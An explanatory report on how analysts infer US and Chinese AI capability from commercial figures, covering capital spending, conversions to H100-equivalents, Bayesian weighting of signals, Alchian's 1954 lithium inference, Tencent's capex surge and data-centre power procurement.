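# Commercial and financial signals of national AI capability: capital spending, prices, token volumes, revenue and energy

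## How commercial figures can reveal a country's AI capability

Outsiders try to judge a country's AI capability, meaning what its best AI models can do, from figures that companies and markets produce in the ordinary course of business. These include what companies spend on data centres, how much electricity they contract for, what they charge for the use of their models, how much those models are used and what revenue the business earns. None of these figures measures capability directly, so analysts have to infer it, and the inference can go wrong at several points. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China.

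### Why a government cannot simply ask

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" in its March 2026 threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Congress had already required a more exact assessment in the annual defence act. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a committee of senior Pentagon officials must assess where adversaries' AI is heading, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. In June 2026 Harrigan, a congressman from North Carolina, proposed a permanent Pentagon cell to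 monitor China's progress continuously, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

A government that underestimates a rival's AI capability may prepare too late, and one that overestimates it may cut corners on safety to win a race the rival is not running. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a single government-led effort should protect itself, cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress, and recommends devoting serious intelligence resources to finding out the truth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and describes existing assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments can therefore look at the same industry and disagree about who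 is ahead, and in the worst case both enter a confrontation expecting to win.

A government cannot reliably learn a rival's AI capability by asking, for reasons the political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Private information can prevent this. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has reasons to misrepresent them, since exaggeration may deter a challenge or win concessions, while concealment protects a plan that depends on surprise. Fearon showed that a costless announcement then teaches the listener nothing, because if the listener reacted to it, the speaker would announce whatever drew the best reaction, true or not. Before the war of 1904, for example, Russian leaders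 felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better information but could not usefully share it. The Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon concluded that an informative signal must be costly in such a way that a weaker state might not wish to send it.

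Business figures look promising by that standard because they often reflect real spending. Building a data centre, for example, costs far more than announcing one. But expense alone does not meet Fearon's condition, which requires the cost to deter the weak more than the strong. A rich country that has fallen behind may outspend the leader precisely because it is behind. Companies also write their accounts mainly for investors, customers and tax authorities rather than foreign analysts, which removes one motive for misrepresentation but adds others, such as wanting a high share price.

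### Tokens, models and chips

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters until the output improves. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with every request.

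Models read and write in tokens, which are small units of text, image or video. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 600-word letter is about 800 tokens. Companies that build a model into their own software usually send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the company that runs the model charges them per million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million, a business that had a model read 10,000 such letters a day would use 8 million tokens and pay $16 each day.

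Some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models and sell access to them without paying or telling the developer. For example, an American company can earn money by running a Chinese open-weight model on American servers, while the Chinese developer receives neither the revenue nor the usage records. This makes it harder to assign tokens or income to a country.

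Training and inference both run on specialised chips that differ in power, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, so 10,000 chips with half that power count as 5,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's total stood at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. With no official register to consult, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, inferred the size of this physical stock from commercial sources: earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports on five vendors (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei).

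### From money to capability

Money buys chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them, which together provide compute, the computing power available for AI. Compute is used to train models and then run them. People and companies use the models, which brings in revenue, and part of that revenue is spent on more chips. Each signal measures one stage of this process.

| Signal | Link at which it is read | What it bears on most directly |
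|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) | Money turning into chips and buildings | Inputs |
| Electricity contracts | Power for data centres | Inputs |
| API prices | Sale of access to models | Cost of running models; best capability only if buyers pay extra for it |
| Usage shares on routing platforms (services that pass developers' requests to many companies' models) | Choice between models | Spread of use, with some bearing on capability |
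| Token totals | Use of models | Spread of use |
| Revenue | Payment for use | Spread of paid use |
| Market valuations | Investors' expectations of later revenue | Expected use and profit |

The right-hand column separates things that people often confuse when they call a country "ahead". Inputs are the money, chips and power a country has committed. Best capability is the level of its strongest model, even if only a few laboratories can use that model. Spread of use is how much of the economy and the state works with AI, perhaps with quite modest models. No row in the table gives direct evidence of best capability, which is what governments most often want to know.

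In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described a Chinese AI policy that does not aim at AGI. Through programmes such as "AI Plus", Chinese policymakers want to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government services, while the country's top models trail the American ones by several months or more. A steep rise in Chinese token use would fit that policy equally well whether or not the best Chinese model had caught up.

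Each step from spending to capability also loses information. Working chips come after the spending, sometimes long after. A chip's owner may not be its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers work mainly on capacity rented from other companies. Adding up the chips that a country's companies own can therefore misstate the compute available to its developers, particularly if they rent abroad. The AI Chip Users data set covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which are all American companies or parts of one, so it offers no Chinese figure for comparison. Developers then divide their compute between research, training and inference. One with a hugely popular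 chatbot may have little left for training a better model, and two teams with equal compute may get unequal results because one has better methods or data.

AI capability also does not guarantee national power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that even a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would have to apply the technology to valuable tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means. CNAS also warns that AGI might arrive without any distinct, observable moment, and recommends that the United States develop ways to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Commercial figures are better for tracking inputs than performance. The same is true of the sources that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would have an intelligence service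 watch, such as grid data on data centres' energy use and evidence of chip smuggling.

### How much a figure should change an estimate

A useful signal is one that an analyst would be much more likely to see if capability were high than if it were low. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of the figure if capability is high, divided by the probability of the same figure if capability is low. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the analyst multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio:

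odds after = odds before × P(figure | high) ÷ P(figure | low)

Suppose an analyst thinks a country has a one-in-three chance of having a model that matches the world's best and a two-in-three chance of trailing by a year, so the odds that it has caught up are 1 to 2. The analyst then learns that foreign companies, which are free to choose any model, have begun to pay a premium for this country's. The analyst estimates a 60% chance of this happening if the country had caught up and a 20% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which changes the odds to 3 to 2 and raises the probability that the country has caught up from 33% to 60%.

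Suppose instead that a ministry announces a record national token total. Ministries like to announce records, so the analyst puts the probability of such an announcement at 95% if the country has caught up and 90% if it has not. The ratio is about 1.06, which raises the probability that the country has caught up only from 33% to 34.5%. Even if the total is accurate, it barely changes the estimate because the ministry was almost as likely to announce it if the country had not caught up. No announcement would have been stronger evidence, since its probability is 5% if the country has caught up and 10% if it has not. That ratio of one half would lower the analyst's estimate from 33% to 20%.

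Richards Heuer had taught the same discipline without the arithmetic in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which is drawn from articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells analysts to draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They then judge how much each item helps to tell the hypotheses apart, which he called its "diagnosticity", and delete the items that do not help at all. Heuer also warned that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that no amount of evidence leads to a hypothesis missing from the matrix. In AI, a fall in API prices may come from better engineering, a subsidy or a glut of idle chips, and an analyst who considers only the first explanation will count every price cut as progress.

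The ratio depends on both the figure and the question, so a jump in capital spending can be strong evidence about inputs but weak evidence about the best model. Analysts may multiply ratios only when the figures are independent of one another given the true state of affairs. Two such signals with a ratio of 3 each would raise the analyst's estimate in the example from 33% to 82%. If both come from the same company press release, the second adds no information and the estimate should stay at 60%.

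### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

The best-known case of an outsider inferring a state secret from market figures dates from 1954. Armen Alchian and his fellow economists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military, wondered whether thorium, thallium, beryllium or lithium fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. Herman Kahn, a RAND colleague who knew, would not tell him. Alchian looked up the producers of each metal in a government yearbook, got their share prices from a broker and found that only the Lithium Corporation of America's had climbed. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND's management told him to withdraw it. The memorandum is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with the original prices.

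The first American test of a bomb with lithium fuel, Castle Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954 and yielded 15 megatons, far more than its designers had expected. Lithium Corporation's shares had begun 1953 at $5.25 and ended it at $5.125. By 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the test, they had risen 73% in two months to $8.875. They reached $13.125 on 23 March and $28.75 at the end of December. Over 1954 they returned 461%, compared with 61% to 64% for the three other metal producers that Newhard followed and 43% for the Dow Jones index. Alchian remembered a larger rise before the test, from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, but in Newhard's data the price reached $13 only three weeks after the test.

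Several conditions made the inference work. Alchian had a short list of possible answers and knew that the right one was probably on it. Lithium Corporation did little besides lithium, so news about the metal moved the whole company; Newhard left out DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto because they were too large and varied for one metal to affect their share prices noticeably. Comparing Lithium Corporation with the other producers ruled out a general boom in metals or the stock market as the explanation. People with inside knowledge could trade on it, since the main American laws against insider trading came decades later. Because they bought shares to make money, not to tell anyone about the bomb, their purchases were informative in a way that an official statement would not have been.

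The evidence is weaker than the well-known story suggests. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* had called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, so the share price partly reflected information that was already public. Civilian demand for lithium was also growing, for use in greases, ceramics and air conditioning, and the company's profit for the first half of 1954 was 95% higher than a year before. Newhard found no sudden commercial news that could explain so large a rise by itself. This counts against a purely commercial explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the bomb. A single case, remembered because the guess was right, also can't show how often such guesses are right.

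Newhard suggests that careful study of foreign stock exchanges might expose other governments' secrets in the same way. For AI, most of the conditions Alchian relied on are weaker. There is no short list of possible answers to how strong a country's models are. Amazon, Google and Alibaba, like DuPont, have many lines of business, including advertising and groceries as well as AI. Trading on inside information is now illegal in the United States. Alchian's use of a comparison group is easier to apply to AI. If spending on data centres jumps in every country at once, cheap credit or a fashion among investors may explain it, whereas a jump in one country alone needs an explanation specific to that country.

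## Capital spending: from reported dollars to computing power

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Listed companies publish the figure, usually every quarter, so it is the easiest way to track the money going into computing power. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their total since January to over $515 billion. To meet their own forecasts for the year, they would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter.

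| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

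### What companies count as capex

The total combines unlike figures because these companies do not all count the same things. Google's $51.4 billion is the cash that its parent company, Alphabet, paid for property and equipment during the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Microsoft also counts finance leases, which run for so much of an asset's life that accountants treat them as purchases. Microsoft said on its April earnings call that it records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins (Microsoft, 2026), so one large data centre can add billions to a single quarter's capex even though Microsoft will pay the rent over many years.

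Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion for the quarter to June 2026, including $5.6 billion of finance leases. It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment, which is 13% less than reported capex and is the figure comparable with Google's.

Capex excludes ordinary leases, which accountants call operating leases. In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for the year from about $190 billion to about $175 billion because more of its future leases would count as operating leases. The company had raised its estimate of how long its data centres would last from 15 years to 25, so a 15-year lease that would have covered a building's whole life now covers only 60% of it. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that Microsoft's investment plans were otherwise unchanged. An analyst who compared only the two forecasts would have mistaken the accounting change for an 8%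 cut in investment.

Joint ventures can also keep a data centre out of a company's capex. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It has committed to pay its share, about $8 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Fitzgerald could not tell whether this share would appear in Meta's reported capex. The other $33 billion comes from elsewhere, so Meta's capex will include at most a fifth of the construction cost.

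Developers that rent computing power report little or no capex for it, because the owner of the chips reports the purchase. Anthropic, for example, committed to use 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips to train its models, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). A national total should include either the owner's purchase or the developer's rent, since adding both counts the same chips twice.

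Google also makes AI chips (TPUs), which it uses itself and sells to others as complete systems. Systems awaiting sale count as inventory rather than capex. Rijo found that Google's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later, and Google's management linked the third quarter's increase to TPU sales. Those chips will add to computing power, but the spending will appear in the buyer's accounts rather than in Google's capex.

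Capex also includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex. The rest of Amazon, including warehouses and deliveries, spent nearly $28 billion. At Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, capex covers office campuses, land use rights and intellectual property as well as data centres and computing equipment, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026).

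### Turning Google's $51.4 billion into chips

An analyst who wants to know how much computing power a company's capex has bought can estimate it in H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e added = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ all-in cost per H100e

The all-in cost covers the chip and its share of the server, memory and network, but not the building. The result then has to be shifted in time, because companies do not start using equipment the day they pay for it.

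Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that the "vast majority" of third-quarter capex went on technical infrastructure. About 65% of that paid for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centres. If "vast majority" means between 85% and 95%, Google spent $28 billion to $32 billion on servers and networking. Some of those machines store files or run ordinary software. Google does not publish the portion used for AI, but 70% to 95% is a plausible range.

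The cost per H100e is harder to find, but the cost of a whole data centre gives a rough guide. S&P Global puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $25 billion to $30 billion, using an estimate from September 2025 that leaves out custom chips such as TPUs. Microsoft's accounts suggest a higher figure of roughly $36 billion per gigawatt, since it spent $73 billion over two quarters in which it added about two gigawatts, although some of that money paid for sites that had not yet opened. If 65% of the cost goes on servers and networking, as at Google, that equipment costs between $16 billion and $24 billion per gigawatt.

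An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so one gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt. If they need half as much power per H100e, a gigawatt supports 1.4 million H100e. Dividing the lowest equipment cost by 1.4 million and the highest by 700,000 gives a range of about $12,000 to $34,000 per H100e.

| Google, third quarter of 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
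|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Share spent on technical infrastructure | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of that spent on servers and networking | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Share of that used for AI | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Money spent on AI servers | $19.9 billion | $25.6 billion | $30.2 billion |
| All-in cost per H100e | $34,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| H100e added | 0.6 million | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |

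The middle estimate of 1.3 million H100e is nearly 9% of the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world in January 2026. The high estimate is more than four times the low one, even though Google published its capex to the nearest million dollars. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cost per H100e, which varies almost threefold, while spending on AI servers varies by about 50%. Knowing which chips Google installed would therefore improve the estimate more than a finer breakdown of its spending. The spending and the cost per H100e must also cover the same items. Dividing all $51.4 billion by a cost that excludes buildings would give 2.6 million H100e, twice the middle estimate.

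The share of capex spent on servers changes quickly, so analysts need to recalculate it regularly. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2025 went to processors. A year later, short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up about three quarters of $45.2 billion, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Total capex had risen by 30%, but the part spent on computing power had nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of that increase reflects higher memory and storage prices. July's accounting change probably also raised the share spent on servers, because it removed building leases from capex.

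The date when the chips enter service is also uncertain. Microsoft says that it nearly halved "dock-to-live", the time between a chip's delivery and its first useful work, in its largest regions over the year to June 2026, but it has not published the number of days. Payment may also come before or after delivery, so some of Google's third-quarter cash may have paid for servers that were already running. A delay of zero to three quarters would put the new chips into service between the summer of 2026 and the middle of 2027. Some will replace worn-out machines, since Google expects servers to last about six years. The formula gives the number of H100e added, without subtracting those that Google retires.

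### How much of the increase is price

A rise in capital spending may mean a company is buying more equipment or paying more for the same equipment. Companies rarely separate the two, but Microsoft did in April 2026, when it attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion forecast to higher component prices. At the old prices, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion.

The effect on computing power is larger than that 13%, because the components go mainly into servers. About two thirds of Microsoft's capex at the time was for short-lived assets, which would be $127 billion out of $190 billion. If the whole $25 billion fell on those assets, Microsoft was paying $127 billion for equipment that would previously have cost $102 billion, a price rise of about 25%. At those prices, a fixed server budget would buy about a fifth less equipment.

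New chip designs, by contrast, can lower the cost of computing power. Microsoft says that its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centres. The cost per H100e can therefore fall even while memory prices rise. An analyst needs to know both what the parts cost and which generation of chip a company bought, and general inflation figures help little with either.

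Better software can also raise output without new equipment. Microsoft reported that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistants between January and July 2026 by improving chips, systems and software together. The software part of such a gain would not show up in capex or in a count of H100e, even though the service could handle more work.

### Commitments to future spending

Companies also disclose what they have contracted to buy or rent in later years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of capex at the 2026 rate. But they include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so not all of them will become computing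 power.

Microsoft had signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not begun by the end of June, most of them for data centres. They start at various dates up to mid-2033, according to techstock01's newsletter *Microsoft*, which cites the company's annual report. Many may never appear in Microsoft's capex, because the company now assigns its buildings a longer life, which turns finance leases into operating leases. *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a brief that 金融界 carried and labelled as AI-generated, puts the commitments of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle above $3 trillion. That total mixes leases, construction, energy and equipment, so it is useful mainly for its order of magnitude.

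A signed contract is better evidence of intent than a forecast, and in Fearon's terms a more credible signal, because breaking it usually costs money. But commitments are still better evidence of what a company expects to need than of what it will have. Suppliers may deliver late, and a buyer with too much capacity can try to renegotiate the dates or pay to get out.

Google's guarantees for data centres and power equipment that belong to other companies come to $98.5 billion, according to Rijo, and Google pays only if the tenants fail to. These guarantees may help to get a data centre built without Google ever spending the money.

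In July an analyst asked Microsoft how it would protect itself if the industry built too much. Hood answered that the company could slow its purchases of servers, the largest part of its spending, because they have fairly short lead times. She said it could also change the timing of much of its construction. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone was reading about 1873, when a boom in American railway building ended in a financial panic.

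The companies can no longer comfortably fund these commitments from their own businesses. Google's capex in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion for the latest twelve months. They can keep spending at this rate only if their profits grow or investors keep funding them.

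### When spending falls short because supply does

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), less than its forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood blamed delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver and said that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion but expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter, which suggests that the spending was delayed rather than cancelled.

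A shortage does not always reduce capex, though. If sellers raise prices, buyers may spend more without receiving more equipment. Buyers may also purchase available equipment earlier than planned. In the third quarter of 2025, when Microsoft was already short of capacity, it spent $34.9 billion after predicting $30 billion. Directions on Microsoft quoted Hood as saying at the time, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend."

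So capex alone can't show whether a company has lost interest in buying more chips or can't get them. If it has lost interest, it should have spare capacity, and chip rental prices should be steady or falling. If supply is the problem, rental prices should rise, customers should have to wait and buyers should be willing to pay in advance. In July Hood cited prices in the spot market, where companies buy capacity at short notice, as a sign of the shortage. Her explanation also suited Microsoft, since executives would rather tell investors about excess demand than about a failed forecast, but outsiders can check prices.

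### Tencent's sudden increase

Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, about 528% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). The growth rate is so high partly because these figures imply capex of only about 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, Tencent's capex rose from about 7% of its revenue to 39%, nearly matching Google's, which rose from 23% to 40%.

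Tencent's low figure for 2025 has at least two possible explanations. The company may have chosen to wait, or it may have been unable to buy the chips it wanted, because US export controls restrict which American chips Chinese companies can obtain. 智东西 calculates from Tencent's cash flow that the company paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing power in the third quarter of 2026. That fits a buyer worried about supply, since buyers have little reason to pay in advance when computing power is plentiful. This is only indirect evidence about 2025, because Tencent's plans may have changed in between.

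These advance payments also make the capex figure harder to interpret. They were larger than Tencent's entire reported capex, so at least part of them must fall outside it, but adding the two together could count some money twice. The payments are also for chips that have yet to arrive. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reported that James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, described the payments in the second and third quarters as abnormally high. He expected advance payments to decline now that Tencent had secured long-term contracts, while cash capex stayed near its peak through 2027. Capex growth could therefore be close to zero by the end of that year even as Tencent kept installing chips at a high rate.

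Tencent accounts for only part of China's private-sector capital spending. Alibaba also publishes its capex, but its financial year ends in March, so its annual total covers different months from Tencent's. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not publicly listed and does not have to publish quarterly accounts. Outsiders mostly rely on press reports about its budget, which are weaker evidence than accounts of money already spent.

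### Why the ratio in dollars differs from the ratio in compute

At an illustrative rate of seven yuan to the dollar, Tencent spent $11.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Google spent 4.4 times as much. Google did not necessarily add 4.4 times as much computing power. By the conversion formula, the ratio of H100e added is:

ratio in compute = ratio in dollars × (Google's AI server share ÷ Tencent's) × (Tencent's cost per H100e ÷ Google's)

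If both companies spent the same share of their capex on AI servers but Tencent paid 50% more per H100e, Google would have added 6.6 times as much compute as Tencent. Tencent might have paid more because it had to use weaker chips, which need more servers and networking for the same computing power, or because it bought scarce chips through intermediaries. If Tencent still paid 50% more per H100e but spent 75% of its capex on AI servers, perhaps because land and construction cost it less, while Google spent 50%, as in the middle estimate above, the two effects would cancel out and the ratio would return to 4.4.

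No published figure shows which case is closer to the truth, so a ratio in dollars should be given as a range at least as wide as the one for Google's chips. A national comparison also has to add spending by state-owned operators and public funds, which private companies' accounts leave out. It must also count the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad as part of China's computing power, although their cost appears in the foreign owners' capex.

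## Energy procurement: from megawatts to chips

Analysts can estimate how many chips a company has from its electricity supply as well as from its accounts. AI chips draw a fairly predictable amount of power, and a large data centre needs so much that its owner must deal with utilities, regulators and equipment suppliers months or years before the chips start running. Engineers measure this power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW each). San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put three American AI data centres above that level in early November.

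### What a power supply leaves on record

A developer usually begins by asking a utility for a grid connection, sometimes years before the data centre opens. The request commits the developer to little, because withdrawing costs far less than building. Transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate cited in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Tian and Wen, 2026). Some American grid operators publish forecasts of new demand, often without naming the customer. China's state-owned grid companies publish little about individual applicants.

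In a power purchase agreement, a company contracts to buy a plant's electricity for a number of years. Leaving the contract usually costs money, but the company often starts paying only when the plant delivers. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030*, a trade-press account of IEA research, puts agreements tied to small modular reactors at 45 GW, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. The newer figure is more than twice the 20.4 GW that the 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* could draw at full load. Most of these reactors are still only projects, so the agreements mainly indicate how much power the buyers hope to use in the 2030s.

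American permit documents, which local governments commonly post online, reveal more about individual sites. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and the owner needs an air-quality permit to run them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the application may list each generator's power, the number of buildings and even blueprints. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, though this is becoming less reliable at the largest AI data centres. A permit also doesn't oblige a company to build.

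Chinese records are patchier, though sometimes very specific. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported Bloomberg's findings from Chinese documents, including the type of chip developers intended to install. These plans do not prove that anyone obtained the restricted chips.

Later traces are physical, such as the gas turbines that some owners install on site to avoid waiting for the grid. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed turbines for its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, just across the state border in Mississippi. Groups that sued in April 2026 over missing permits believed there were 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The images gave the more complete count, even in a country with public permits.

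| Trace | Can the company back out? | Public in the United States? | Public in China? | Time before operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Yes, fairly cheaply | Some totals, often without names | Rarely | Often years |
| Power purchase agreement | Usually at a cost | Often announced | Sometimes announced | Often years |
| Building or air-quality permit | Yes | Often, in local databases | Some local notices | Usually a year or more |
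| Substation | Only by abandoning money already spent | Visible from above | Often hidden inside a building | Varies, but before the site uses grid power |
| On-site turbines | Yes, by moving or reselling them | Visible from above; some permits | Visible from above | About six weeks in one case |
| Cooling equipment | Only by abandoning money already spent | Usually visible from above | Usually visible from above | About two to five months in two cases |

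The short times in the last two rows come from dated satellite images. At Colossus 2, the turbines were in place but not fully connected on 8 September 2025, and the first chips were running by 19 October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). In Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, one building had cooling towers by March 2026 and was operating by mid-May. At another campus in Inner Mongolia, chillers were visible in February 2025 and the first building opened around July, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

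Whole sites take longer, from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Early signs of a project therefore help to forecast computing power, but developers can easily abandon the project at that stage. The equipment that proves serious commitment gives only a few months' notice.

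### Converting megawatts into H100e

Part of a data centre's electricity runs cooling, lighting and power supplies. The rest, called IT power, runs the computers. The conversion therefore has two steps:

IT power = total site power ÷ overhead factor

H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per H100e

Epoch AI normally uses an overhead factor of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which run unusually efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else. An analyst who already has a figure for IT power does not need to apply this factor.

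Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips, has one of its largest data centres in Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e. With an overhead factor of 1.4, the whole site could draw 238 MW. Dividing that total by 2.1 kW without removing the overhead would give 113,000 H100e, which is 40% too many.

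The same arithmetic gives very different results at other sites. The figures below also draw on Epoch AI's pages for *Google Omaha* (2026) and *Colossus 1* (2026), and on its changelog, *AI data centers updates* (2026).

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
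| Colossus 1, US | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.2 kW |
| Google Omaha, US | Several generations of Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
| Colossus 2, US (August 2026) | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner, US | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 kW |

Chip efficiency explains most of the difference. An Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100 and, with its share of the server and network, uses about 1.5 kW at Horinger. A chip at Colossus 2 has 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 and uses about 2.2 kW. It therefore delivers more than three times the computing power of the 910C for around 40% more electricity. In 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compared whole systems and found a similar result. Huawei's system needed about 2.5 times as much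 power as Nvidia's for the same computing.

Data centres with similar power can differ in compute, even within one country. In early November 2026, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle had more IT power than Colossus 2 (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but about a quarter less compute. The factor used to convert power to compute also goes out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that leading systems' performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 each year, so an analyst who uses a two-year-old factor for a new site could underestimate its compute by more than 40%.

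The $6.4 billion works out at about $79,000 per H100e, against $32,000 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI assumes that every site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, whatever its chips or location, so this gap only reflects the difference in power per H100e and is not separate evidence that Chinese computing power costs more. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reported that another Chinese campus, Envision's Galaxy, had delivered its first 120 MW at "one-fifth the cost". If Chinese construction is even somewhat cheaper, the $79,000 is too high.

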